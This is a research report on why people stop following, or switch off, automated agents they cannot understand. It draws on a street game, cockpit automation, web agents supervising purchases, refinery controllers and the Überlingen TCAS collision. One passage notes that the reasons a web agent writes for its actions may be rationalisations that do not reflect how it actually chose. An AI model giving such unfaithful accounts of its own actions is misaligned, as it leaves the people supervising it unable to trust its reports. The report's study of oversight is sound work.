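# Why people take manual control from automated agents they cannot interpret

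## The claim and the street game it came from

An automated agent is a system that acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include autopilots, satellite navigation units and the software that assigns jobs to delivery drivers. Many of these systems also tell people what to do, such as to climb, turn left or collect a particular parcel next. When people cannot see what an agent is doing, or when its instructions get in the way of what they are trying to do, they often stop following it and do the work themselves.

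An agent that records only whether people carried out its instructions cannot tell disobedience from other reasons for not following them. In 2013, Moran, Pantidi and colleagues argued in *Team Reactions to Voiced Agent Instructions in a Pervasive Game* that such an agent should not assume disobedience. Their evidence came from a game in the streets of a British city, in which a computer program phoned the players and told them where to go next. Players ignored the program even though its information was always correct.

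### Terms

*Automation*, a textbook chapter on human–computer interaction, describes automation as technology that performs a task or subtask on a user's behalf. The user must still decide what to delegate, watch how it goes, and step in if needed.

An instruction tells a person to do a specific thing. Moran and colleagues distinguish instructions from the recommendations, diagnoses and explanations that most advisory software produces, which a person can treat as information only. The distinction is slight in practice, since their own program worded its instructions as friendly advice.

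Manual control means directly doing a task, or part of one, that the agent would otherwise do or direct. For example, a driver using a satnav steers, brakes and changes gear herself, while the device only chooses the route. If she mutes the voice halfway home and takes a road she knows, she has gone back to manual control of the route, although she is operating the car just as she did before. Reversion to manual control is a person's own choice to stop using or following the agent and to act directly.

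In a handover, unlike a reversion, the agent starts the change to manual control. For example, a car that keeps itself in lane on the motorway may sound a chime to signal that the driver should take the wheel because the lane markings have disappeared. The system has a record of the reason for a handover, but after a reversion it has a record only that the person stopped following.

Some cases fall between the two because the agent does not request the takeover and the person hardly chooses it. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report on several years of research into airline cockpits, describes automation that silently corrects for a growing problem such as ice or engine trouble. The crew may notice nothing until the automation has almost run out of room to correct, and then they take over late and unprepared.

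### The game

The game, Cargo, was a 2012 project with the street game company Slingshot, according to the University of Nottingham's project page, *Cargo (2012)*. It mixed a treasure hunt with tag. Teams of six to eight players had an hour to get one of their members, the Cargo, out of the city before the game's police caught them, and they needed credits to do it.

Players earned credits at 14 game stations in pubs, cafés, bookshops and art galleries, within an area of about 600 by 300 metres. Each station was a cardboard box with a card reader and a loudspeaker, and players checked in by swiping a card. A live station gave the player credit, while a dead one wiped out their total, and players had to work out which stations were live.

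They had help from a program that Moran and colleagues called the Instructor. Each time a player checked in, the program compared the state of the game with a list of rules and placed a phone call if one applied. A synthetic voice addressed the player by name and repeated the message until the player hung up. After a check-in at a live station, the message usually recommended another station. If the player had not followed the last recommendation, the message instead asked whether the player distrusted the Instructor. Other calls told the Cargo not to check in, or announced that someone had enough credit to win. The organisers triggered the calls that opened and closed the game by hand.

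The players knew almost nothing about this. According to the rules in their game pack, they would get calls with useful information, and using it would be vital to their success or failure. They couldn't see what the program was tracking, weren't told how it picked a station, and had no way to reply.

The Instructor never sent anyone to a dead station, so players risked nothing by obeying every call. But it dealt with players one at a time, so it could send teammates who checked in together at the same box to different stations. Each instruction was sound on its own, but following them all split up the team, and no call explained why.

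The game had 112 players, 71 in the first session and 41 in the second, who each paid £15. The Instructor made 1,310 calls, nearly twelve per player. A researcher followed and filmed each of four teams, two per session. The researchers also interviewed some players afterwards and kept the server logs. Most of the findings come from the films, and so from roughly 24 to 32 people. Three of the filmed teams were close-knit, with several players who already knew each other, while the fourth was less united and its members quarrelled.

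### Why players did not follow the Instructor

Some players ignored calls unintentionally. The streets were noisy and the synthetic voice was hard to follow, so players misheard station names and passed the garbled names on to their team. One player said the Instructor was lying because it had announced that the whole team had lost its points, when the team had not. The system contained no such message. He had misheard a call, and that gave him a reason to distrust the next one.

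Timing had a similar effect. A player who got a call while running was unlikely to act on it and might not take it in at all. In one filmed scene, a team stands over its maps trying to reconcile three venues when a policeman comes up behind them. Everyone runs, and nobody follows any of the three instructions.

Teams were also less likely to go to a station the further away it was. In one exchange, some players have calls sending them to the Lanes and another has a call sending him to John Street. He points out that the Lanes are close, and they all go there. Under the Instructor's rules, the John Street player would count as not having followed its advice, but the team had two instructions, could carry out only one of them together, and picked the nearer station.

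Several players also discounted any message that would split the team up, because they thought staying together was the main point of the game. They began to think such messages were false, not just less important, and took the conflict with the team's plan as evidence against the Instructor. One player said, "You know we have all been given different information, so ignore it."

Whether a team followed an instruction also depended on who was in it and who led it. In some teams one or two people chose where everybody went, so the person holding the phone might want to obey but not do so. In the quarrelsome team, some players turned their backs to take calls and did not tell the others what they had heard, so those instructions could not shape what the team did.

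Most of the films show some mistrust of the Instructor. Within the first few calls, players decided it was either an ally or a trickster, and some still thought it was a trickster even after its advice had earned them credits. One team considered ignoring the final call, which told them that the game was over and they had lost, because they thought it might be a trap. The standard call promised "a lot of points" at the next station, so several teams expected more than the usual 100, but they got 100. The Instructor was therefore "always correct" only in the narrow sense that the stations were always live, and some players felt that the calls had oversold them. Moran and colleagues conclude that correct information does not earn trust by itself, because the user must also perceive it as correct.

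After the game, several players said they had trusted the Instructor because they had found a reward at every place it named. They may have been different people from the doubters, or the same people speaking after they had seen the final score.

Players often lost nothing by ignoring a call. Anyone who skipped the recommended station and happened on another live one still collected the credits, as at least one player noticed. The Instructor's knowledge was valuable because it removed the risk of hitting a dead station, but a player could not easily see a loss they had avoided. One team set out to test what happened to people who disobeyed, but most of the ignoring in the films looks much less deliberate.

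Cargo produced no count of how many instructions players followed. A later game, from a group that included two of the same researchers, did. In 2014 Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, in *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, had 16 people rescue virtual casualties and supplies from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each rescue needed two players with the right roles, and a planning agent paired them up and assigned the targets. Players followed 30 of its 51 instructions, but the rate depended heavily on what the instruction would disturb:

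| Situation when the instruction arrived | Instructions | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Players could stay with their current partner | 23 | 21 |
| Players had to change partner after a finished task | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction interrupted a task under way | 18 | 4 |

The numbers are small, and the effects of interruption are hard to isolate because most interruptions also required a new partner. When the new partner was out of sight, players followed only 1 instruction in 17. Still, the agent and its planning method were the same throughout, so a general distrust of machines cannot explain the fall from 91% to 22%. Players were not especially obedient to people either. They acted on only 5 of the 16 messages about tasks and teams that a human headquarters sent during the same sessions, though some of those messages contradicted the agent.

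Jiang and colleagues also gave their players a button for rejecting an instruction. Of the 16 instructions to join a distant partner that players did not follow, they rejected 11 with the button and let the other 5 lapse without responding.

### The claim as a chain of premises

Moran and colleagues drew five design recommendations from Cargo. One of them has the heading "Ignored instructions are not equivalent to non-compliance", and the reasoning under it takes only a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

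1. An agent's intentions and activities are relatively invisible to the people who work with it.
2. Its instructions therefore take more mental effort to interpret and evaluate, and people may fail to understand them or may feel that they conflict with their immediate goals.
3. Instead of engaging with the agent, people revert to manual or direct control, often to regain their own understanding of the situation or their command of it.
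4. So an ignored instruction does not show that the person purposefully refused it, and the agent should not judge it that way.

The chain starts with poor observability, meaning roughly that a person needs a lot of mental work to grasp what the agent is doing and will do next. Cargo shows how this can lead to a sense of conflict. Teams that didn't know all the recommended stations were live thought the Instructor was only trying to separate them. Had they known, they might have seen a reason to split up and regroup, as some teams that came to trust the Instructor did.

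The conclusion that ignoring an instruction is different from refusing it is easier to defend than the argument leading to it. A single player who misheard a station name is enough to prove it, and Cargo has plenty of such players. The step about manual control is not needed for that proof, but it adds the explanation that people who ignore an agent are often trying to regain a sense of what is going on. If the explanation is right, an agent that repeats itself more firmly will do little good, and one that shows more of its workings might do a lot. That makes this step the most useful one in the argument for a designer, although it is also the one for which the game offers the least evidence.

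Moran and colleagues use "non-compliance" to mean purposeful refusal in the heading of their recommendation, but they use it more loosely earlier in the paper. In one place they write of "disobeying" even though the reasons they list include not having heard. This report therefore uses "non-compliance" for any case in which a person does not carry out an instruction, whatever the reason. It uses "defiance" only for cases in which the person understands the instruction, could follow it, and rejects the agent's claim to direct them. In these terms, the recommendation says that non-compliance is not equivalent to defiance.

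The narrower definition also resolves a small puzzle about reversion. The driver who mutes her satnav ignores the next turn on purpose, but she may still accept the device as a proper source of directions. She has stopped using it for now and may well turn it on again tomorrow.

### How far the game supports the claim

The players in Cargo did all the walking and swiping themselves from the start, so they had no agent to switch off. The only job they could take back from the Instructor was choosing the next station, and they could do that without deciding to, by wandering into the nearest pub that had one. The game therefore shows in detail how people don't follow instructions, but it shows reversion to manual control only in a limited sense. Moran and colleagues also did not measure whether players who went their own way understood the game better afterwards.

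For the step about manual control, they cite *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), an argument about design in settings where failure can have grave consequences. Christoffersen and Woods hold that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. Their remedy combines observability with directability, or how easily a person can redirect an agent without taking over the whole task.

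Woods, writing with Sarter, had made the point about takeover more bluntly four years earlier. Users who can see what is wrong with a machine's solution but cannot adjust it are powerless to influence it "in any way other than through manual takeover". The system then has only two settings, fully automatic and fully manual. This motive is somewhat different from the one in the Cargo paper. These users still understand the situation well enough to see the fault, and they take over because they have no way to make a smaller correction. Both motives could be present in the same cockpit, but they call for different fixes.

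The same report contains cases that point the other way. Woods and Sarter heard from many sources about pilots who spent too long trying to make a mode of the automation work when they could have flown the aircraft more directly. Asked why they had not turned it off, such pilots might reply that it was not doing what it should, so they had tried to make it do what they had programmed. They were in the situation the claim describes, unable to see what the automation was doing while it blocked their goal, yet they kept using it. One training manager thought the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off", which would hardly need teaching if confusion reliably led people to take manual control. Moran and colleagues themselves mention a cruder example, in which some drivers have followed satnav directions past road signs and into rivers.

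People expect tricks in a street game, so the players who suspected a trap were being reasonable, even though they were wrong. Moran and colleagues say they did not design Cargo to mimic real situations or to yield general findings, and they wanted controlled experiments and two-way communication next. Yet they believe their recommendations apply to human–agent interaction in general, including agents that instruct one person at a time. The recommendation about ignored instructions may well apply that broadly, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the game.

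In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies the argument from aviation to current AI agents. The paper draws on a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that crews who struggle to change the configuration of their automation can end up taking over late, with a bumpy transfer of control.

Cargo could not settle several questions that therefore need evidence from cockpits, cars and control rooms. One is whether people take over less when they can see more of what an agent is doing. Another is whether they still take over when they understand an instruction but want something else. It is also unclear why one person takes control while another, just as confused, keeps pressing buttons. Finally, if people do take over in order to understand, we need to know whether they understand more afterwards.

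## What it takes to see what an agent is doing

An airliner's main flight display includes small text labels, called flight mode annunciations, that show what the autopilot is set to do. Pilots can read them at any time, but Woods and Sarter found that pilots still had trouble keeping track of mode changes. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

These labels have very low observability, which in Woods and Sarter's terms means that a person must do a lot of mental work to extract meaning from the available data. Observability depends on the person and the moment as well as on the display. A pilot who can easily check a label during a quiet stretch of cruise may find it useless during a busy approach.

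Woods and Sarter judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. The mode labels do badly on this test because a pilot usually has to suspect a change before the label helps. They add that telling pilots to look harder or to call out each change generally doesn't work.

### What observability is not

Available data can still take a great deal of work to understand. At the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, the model behind one unit's controller has 44 input variables and 64 variables that the controller tries to keep within limits. Commercial software usually presents such controllers as static tables and message logs. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues describe these displays as cumbersome even for experienced users. An operator can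 look up any of the 108 values, but has to work out from them why the controller is closing a particular valve.

Sometimes changing a display's layout is enough to help. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) describes an experiment with two displays for a chemical process. One arranged readings by where the instruments sat in the plant. The other grouped readings by how operators use them, so all the temperatures from a distillation column appeared together. Operators performed better with the second display.

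An explanation of a single output is also different from observability. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) required a web agent running on GPT-4o to write a reason for each action. On a shopping page with emotionally manipulative wording, the agent wrote, "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price." This explains the choice of item, but a user reading it would not learn what else was on the page, whether the wording had affected the choice, or what the agent would click next.

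An agent can be predictable without a display. The owner of a boiler that heats the water at five every morning knows what it will do, even though it sits in a cupboard and has no screen. But if it fails one night, she won't know until she showers and the water is cold.

Observability requires some kind of data, but it doesn't require a readout, an explanation or a forecast. Woods and Sarter point out that in an open workplace a supervisor can notice a colleague working unusually hard and ask about it. The supervisor can notice this without a displayed number or a stated reason, and perhaps without knowing what will happen next.

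These differences matter for the claim because the easiest fixes for an opaque agent are to add another readout or a sentence of explanation, and neither necessarily reduces the mental work.

### How an automation surprise unfolds

An automation surprise is the moment when a person discovers that the agent is doing something other than they believed. The trouble starts well before that moment. In the cockpit, the sequence that Woods and Sarter describe runs roughly like this:

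1. The crew and the automation get out of step. A pilot may make an entry that would be right in one mode while the system is in another (a mode error). Or the system may change mode by itself, because of an earlier entry, its internal logic or its sensor readings.
2. The crew carry on with an outdated idea of what the automation is set up to do. They generally do not notice the mismatch from the displays.
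3. The aircraft does something they did not expect. For example, it flies past the point where it should have started its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off.
4. The crew realise that something is wrong and begin to respond, in whatever time is left.

The crew usually learn about the problem from how the aircraft behaves rather than from the instruments meant to report on the automation. By then they may not have time to recover, and in some accidents the crew's misunderstanding lasted too long.

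Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its user, the user's mental model of how it behaves in different situations has gaps, and there is little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The combination is worse than any one condition because a pilot who has just pressed a button has a reason to check the result, and a pilot who knows the system thoroughly might anticipate a change that no display shows.

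The gaps in pilots' knowledge came partly from how airlines trained them. Training managers said they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic, and modes with the same purpose had different names on different flight decks.

This account draws on studies that Sarter and Woods published between 1992 and 1997, first on flight management systems (the computers that fly a programmed route) and later on the Airbus A320. The studies combined conversations with pilots and airlines, surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions. The simulator sessions gave direct evidence of various problems linked to training and the design of the automation. The same breakdowns happened occasionally in ordinary flying, mostly without consequences, but they contributed significantly to a small number of near misses and accidents.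 Woods and Sarter present much of this as paraphrased remarks from the people they met, so it is better evidence for how surprises unfold than for how often they happen.

It also contains some support for the idea that people use automation less when they cannot follow it. Many of the workarounds that pilots and airlines described restricted the use of parts of the automation, either in general or in difficult situations. One training manager said, "Well, we don't use those features or capabilities." However, people planned these restrictions on the ground, so they are not examples of a confused crew taking over in the air.

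### What a better display would show

Woods and Sarter doubted that small adjustments to the mode labels would achieve much. They set three requirements for new displays. A display should draw attention to events and transitions, whereas the existing labels mostly show the current configuration. It should show what ought to happen next and when. It should also let pilots spot anything abnormal at a glance, without having to read and combine separate items.

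Their model was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's route across the ground and lets a pilot quickly see where the aircraft is heading. They expected vertical navigation to need something similar, such as a side view of the flight path, but thought this would be much harder to design because the problem has four dimensions.

They also considered how automation that silently corrects for ice or engine trouble could alert the crew in time. An alarm at a fixed threshold tends to come too late or too early. A sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the trim would go off far too often to be a useful sign of trouble. They wanted feedback that builds in stages as the automation has more difficulty or moves towards the limit of its authority.

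Adding one alarm for each known problem can make matters worse, because each alarm adds data but also gives the crew more signals to sort through to find the one that matters. The amount of information people have to process also rises with the trouble they are in, so a display that takes effort to use is hardest to use when the crew have the least attention to spare.

### The same gap in web agents

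A web agent clicks and types in a browser to complete tasks for its user, such as ordering a product. It may take many steps after a single request, so it meets the first of the three conditions by design.

There is also evidence for the second condition. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to try simple tasks with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants generally succeeded and were impressed, but they often misjudged what the agents could do. The agents also overwhelmed them with too much communication.

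Tang and colleagues looked more closely at what people notice while they supervise an agent. They built websites containing 16 kinds of dark pattern, interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others. The supervision screen showed the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions in the browser in another.

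Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. The interface showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 participants said they had to infer its intentions. One asked, "Why (does) AI buy this product?" and guessed that it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues think this guessing used up attention that people needed for the web page.

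Participants also tended to look only where the agent went. Some examined the product it had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered no 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. That difference is small for a sample of 22, but it fits what they said in the interviews.

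Even so, people who supervised the agent fell for fewer manipulations than people working alone. They did better in ten of the 16 tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. With pre-ticked boxes, for instance, 80% of them avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone. Operator itself must account for some of the difference, because in an earlier phase without supervision it had avoided eleven of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user for confirmation at the other five.

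The rest of the improvement seems to come from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they had not identified. Stopping an agent because they could not see the reason for its action is also the closest behaviour in the study to taking manual control. But participants were watching recorded videos and showed disagreement by skipping ahead. Nobody had to finish the purchase by hand, so we cannot tell from the study how many would have taken over a real one.

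Adding the missing reasons to the interface is not enough, because reasons can give people more to read and can mislead them. One participant would have preferred the agent to highlight the important terms instead of displaying "a long article" of thoughts. Tang and colleagues warn that the reasons an agent writes may be rationalisations that do not reflect how it arrived at the action.

### Experiments that showed people the agent's reasons

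*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim more directly by varying how much of an agent's reasoning people could see and recording what they did. The study, done for the US Army Research Laboratory, used a simulated convoy of three vehicles and an agent called RoboLeader.

Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the convoy's route, such as threats, fog or heavy traffic. As the convoy approached one, RoboLeader suggested a different route, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original road. Messages from a commander gave participants some basis for deciding by indicating whether the danger was real or had passed. Meanwhile, participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation. Each person completed three missions and received 18 suggestions in total, six of them wrong.

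Each participant saw one of three versions of the agent's messages:

| Version | What the message contained |
|---|---|
| 1 | The recommendation to change route |
| 2 | The recommendation and the reason for it |
| 3 | The recommendation, the reason, and how many hours old the information was |

Wright and colleagues counted how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, and treated this as a sign of complacency. In the first experiment, based on data from 60 people, the map showed dangers only on the current route. Access to the agent's reasons made people less complacent. But adding information that they found ambiguous made them more complacent again, reduced their performance and left their trust less well matched to the agent's reliability. The age of a report is ambiguous in this way, since a danger reported six hours ago may or may not still be there.

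The second experiment also showed participants the dangers on the alternative route. The agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, although ambiguous extra information still appeared to increase it. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. A plausible explanation is that people who can judge both roads for themselves need the agent's reasons less. If so, information about the agent's surroundings matters as much as information about the agent.

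The first result does not fit the claim well. Participants who could not see the agent's reasons were more likely to follow it when they should have refused, which is over-reliance. Poor visibility can evidently lead people to give in as well as to take over. The task may have encouraged this, because participants were busy and the agent was right two times out of three. The experiment also never offered them full manual control, because rejecting a suggestion only meant staying on the existing road, not planning a route themselves.

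Shahab and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a predictive maintenance task, in which a system recommends what to do before equipment fails. Some participants received no explanation, some were told why the system recommended a choice, and some were also told why it had not recommended another. Those who received explanations decided significantly faster and trusted the system more. Shahab and colleagues count the faster decisions as a benefit, whereas Wright and colleagues treated unusually fast decisions as a possible sign that people had stopped deliberating. Measuring speed and trust is not enough to tell which interpretation is right, because people can also accept a bad recommendation quickly and confidently.

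In another study that Shahab and colleagues describe, operators used a model that diagnosed faults in lithium-ion batteries and explained its predictions. The operators lost trust in the model because its predictions often did not match the actual state of the battery. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been unfamiliar with the model's limitations. But if the mismatches were real, losing some trust was reasonable, because people should follow an agent less when they can see that it is unreliable.

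### Operators who switch controllers off

Many refineries and paper mills use model predictive control, in which software repeatedly calculates how to adjust a set of valves, temperatures or pressures together, based on a model of how each adjustment will affect the process. Operators supervise this agent and are usually free to turn it off and go back to simpler controls or run the process by hand.

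Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that an operator may turn the controller off each time they do not understand its actions, possibly for the rest of the shift. They wrote from experience at companies including Honeywell, which sells such systems, and the oil company Saudi Aramco. In one of their examples, a controller looks wrong when it is working properly.

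A paper machine dries paper with steam, and the operator wants the moisture at two points along the machine to stay on target. In the older arrangement, two separate control loops each adjust one steam pressure to correct one moisture reading. When a disturbance pushes both readings off target, the first loop brings its reading back, but the second steam pressure reaches its upper limit, so the second reading stays off target.

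A predictive controller manages both moisture readings together. When the second steam pressure reaches its limit, the controller adjusts the first to help, which pushes the first moisture reading below its target but brings the second closer to its own. To an operator used to separate loops, the controller seems to have overreacted and spoiled a reading that was under control. Forbes and colleagues say that some operators will see the reason at once, but many will not. A refinery controller may have dozens of inputs and outputs, compared with two of each in this example.

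Elnawawi and colleagues show that in larger controllers, tightening the limit on one variable can reverse the direction in which the controller moves another. An operator who tightens a limit as a precaution may see the feed rate fall for no obvious reason. As with indirect mode changes in the cockpit, the person's own input triggers a change they did not ask for.

Practitioners elsewhere in the industry agree that operators disable controllers they cannot follow. Howard Boder, a consultant with 39 years in industry, thinks this is "quite reasonable". His typical case in *Switching off* is an operator who comes back from a long break, or covers someone else's shift, and finds a controller running that nobody has explained to them. He recommends training in the classroom and at the control panel. Forbes and colleagues would also change the display to show where the controller is taking the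 process and which limits are holding a variable off target. These display changes come close to Woods and Sarter's requirement to show the future.

Lack of understanding is only one of the reasons Boder lists. Operators also switch a controller off because its model is wrong, because it leaves out a limit they care about, or because it does not make their work easier. Some simply prefer to run the plant themselves, as some drivers dislike cruise control. The problem he has seen most often is that operators leave the controller on but gradually tighten the limits on what it may adjust until it has no room left to act. At one refinery they had done this to nearly all the controllers on a large unit, and the software meant to optimise the unit had been off for quite a while.

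Other reports from industry point to faults in the controllers themselves. At the Mandan refinery in North Dakota, according to the trade magazine Control, a controller commissioned in 2001 ran for about a year before changes to the process made its models badly inaccurate. The operators then turned most of it off. Seeing its calculations more clearly would not have corrected them, and might have led the operators to turn it off sooner. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* lists mismatched models, misbehaving analysers and sticky valves as common faults. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* adds that some operators return to old habits a few months after the vendor leaves, and some disable a controller because they wrongly blame it for an incident.

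Forbes and colleagues also describe the opposite reaction. Operators who do not understand or trust a controller may hand over all responsibility to it and then blame it for every problem in the process. As with RoboLeader, the same lack of understanding can lead to too much reliance or too little.

These accounts come from people who know the control rooms well, but they are mostly professional judgement and anecdote, and they do not give the share of shut-offs caused by confusion rather than by a bad model. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators*, Ranjan and Kaisare found few studies that had tried to measure the difficulties systematically, and they took their own account of why operators return to manual control from Forbes and colleagues. Agreement between papers in this field may therefore reflect shared sources as much as separate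 observations.

The displays have been slow to improve. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues found in *The MPC elucidator* (2002) that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not properly support operators in monitoring, diagnosing and controlling these systems. They designed a graphical replacement to make the controller easier to understand. Almost twenty years later, Elnawawi and colleagues wrote that the difficulties Guerlain and colleagues had outlined were still common in industry.

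Ranjan and Kaisare have built a simulated plant that could help fill the gap in the evidence. It has two reactors, a separator and a predictive controller, and it records every keystroke and mouse click while operators deal with disturbances and equipment failures. Its screen shows the controller's actions in a table. If some operators used that table and others saw the controller's predicted moves and active limits, researchers could count how often each group switched to manual and check whether the controller had been right when they did.

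## When an instruction conflicts with the user's own goals

A refinery operator may understand exactly why a controller has cut the feed rate and still want to raise it again. A better display will not settle that disagreement. But Moran and colleagues write only that users may "feel" such a conflict, so their claim covers both real conflicts and mistaken impressions of conflict.

### Four kinds of conflict

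A goal conflict occurs when an instruction serves, or appears to serve, a goal different from the user's. This can happen in at least four ways.

An automated agent may serve a goal other than the user's. On a hot afternoon, for example, an electricity company might raise the thermostat settings of customers who have joined a scheme to cut peak demand, even though the families at home want to stay cool.

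The agent and the person may share objectives but weigh them differently. For example, a shop's ordering software may be designed to keep shelves full and waste low, which the manager also wants. The software might schedule one large delivery for Saturday because that keeps the cost of stock lowest. The manager might prefer to hold a little more stock all week so that staff aren't unpacking boxes during the busiest hours.

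The user and the agent may also have different information. Suppose warehouse packing software uses the dimensions in a database to pick the smallest box that will hold an item. The packer sees a handle sticking out of the item, so she reaches for a larger box. She and the software have the same goal, and correcting the database would end the disagreement.

Finally, a person may discover a preference only after seeing the agent act. A learning thermostat, which builds a schedule from a household's past adjustments, might start cooling the bedroom at ten every night. Nobody had told it not to, because the household hadn't thought about it until they were too cold to sleep. People supervising web agents also sometimes step in because they discover a preference while watching the agent work.

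The packer who takes a larger box and the manager who moves a delivery have both overridden the software. New data would resolve the packer's objection but not the manager's, because the manager's goals conflict with the instruction. An agent that receives only a refusal cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Players who rejected a planner's instructions

The radioactive-cloud game that Jiang and colleagues studied is a real example of objectives with different weights. *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* describes the planning agent used in this series of trials, which worked alongside a human commander. The agent assigned tasks to minimise completion time and planned routes that kept players away from significant radiation, allowing for uncertainty about the surroundings and the players' state. It computed approximate solutions because exact ones would have taken too long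 during a game.

Like the planner, the players wanted to finish the rescues and avoid the radiation, but they also cared about things its objective left out, such as staying with a partner they had already found. So they usually followed instructions that let them keep their partner and rarely followed those that interrupted a task. When the planner broke up a pair, it accounted only for the time needed to form a new one. The players had to abandon a half-finished job, find someone who might be out of sight, and hope that this person had agreed to the same plan. Some of their resistance came from different preferences and some may have come from knowing better how long the change would take, but the game's records do not separate the two.

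Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues assume in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* that people will sometimes reject a planner's plans, because no planner can account for every human preference or every feature of the real world. They consider it inefficient to compute a new plan after each rejection.

When a player rejects a plan, the reject button does not record whether the player is tired, has seen a blocked road or wants to stay with a friend, so the next plan may be rejected for the same reason. The planner also has to find something else for the intended partner to do, even though the partner may have been content with the original plan.

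Little was at stake in these games, and a player who wanted to keep a partner could do so by accepting a few virtual casualties. Pilots face a much harder version of the problem.

### Why a collision warning can contradict a controller

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft from their radio transponders. It first warns the crew about traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

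An advisory is close to an order, despite its name. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes the system as a last resort against mid-air collisions that depends on pilots responding immediately and correctly. Under international rules, pilots should follow every advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of research for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

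An air traffic controller, working from radar, is also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The controller has no part in choosing the TCAS advisory and may learn of it only when a pilot reports it over the radio. If he notices the danger at about the same time as TCAS detects it, he may send the crew in the opposite direction. The crew then have two instructions for avoiding the same collision and cannot follow both.

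### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet, and Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both. They collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and everyone on board the two aircraft died.

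BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev crew begin to descend; TCAS tells them to climb and tells the Boeing crew to descend |
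| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official duties on the flight, sitting behind the pilots, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot at the controls then pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Three seconds later, after the controller had repeated his instruction, the pilot pushed the column forward again.

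The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was actually on their left. When the captain asked where it was, the copilot correctly said it was on the left. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

Everyone involved wanted to avoid a collision, so the conflict was over information, not goals. The TCAS units had coordinated an escape in which the Boeing would descend. When the Tupolev crew had to choose, neither they nor the controller knew this, and the word "climb" did not convey it. To the crew, TCAS was contradicting a person who seemed to be managing the situation. If they had known that the Boeing was also descending, they would probably have seen the controller's instruction to descend as the dangerous one.

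The crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch to descend, rejecting a machine's instruction because they were following a person's. Although a pilot was moving the controls by hand, the crew were not trying to manage the encounter by themselves, so "reversion to manual control" describes their decision poorly.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the problem too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the advisory. It also found that the TCAS instructions issued by the international aviation body, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Both pilots and the copilot had received TCAS training within the previous two years, but none of the crew had practised complete flight scenarios in a simulator.

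Clear rules do not entirely remove the problem. In June 2011, a controller's error put an Airbus A319 and a small business jet on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. The jet's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and then a controller cleared them to descend. They descended, against their company's procedures, and passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of the Airbus. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at the company. *TCAS RA Survey*, which recounts the incident, notes that investigators found no explanation for the pilots' actions.

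### How often pilots do not follow TCAS

The reported rate depends heavily on how strictly one defines following. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings of flights over western and central Europe. In more than nine million flight hours, they found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could assess all but 144 of these. Those 144 told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, but the recordings did not include the limits.

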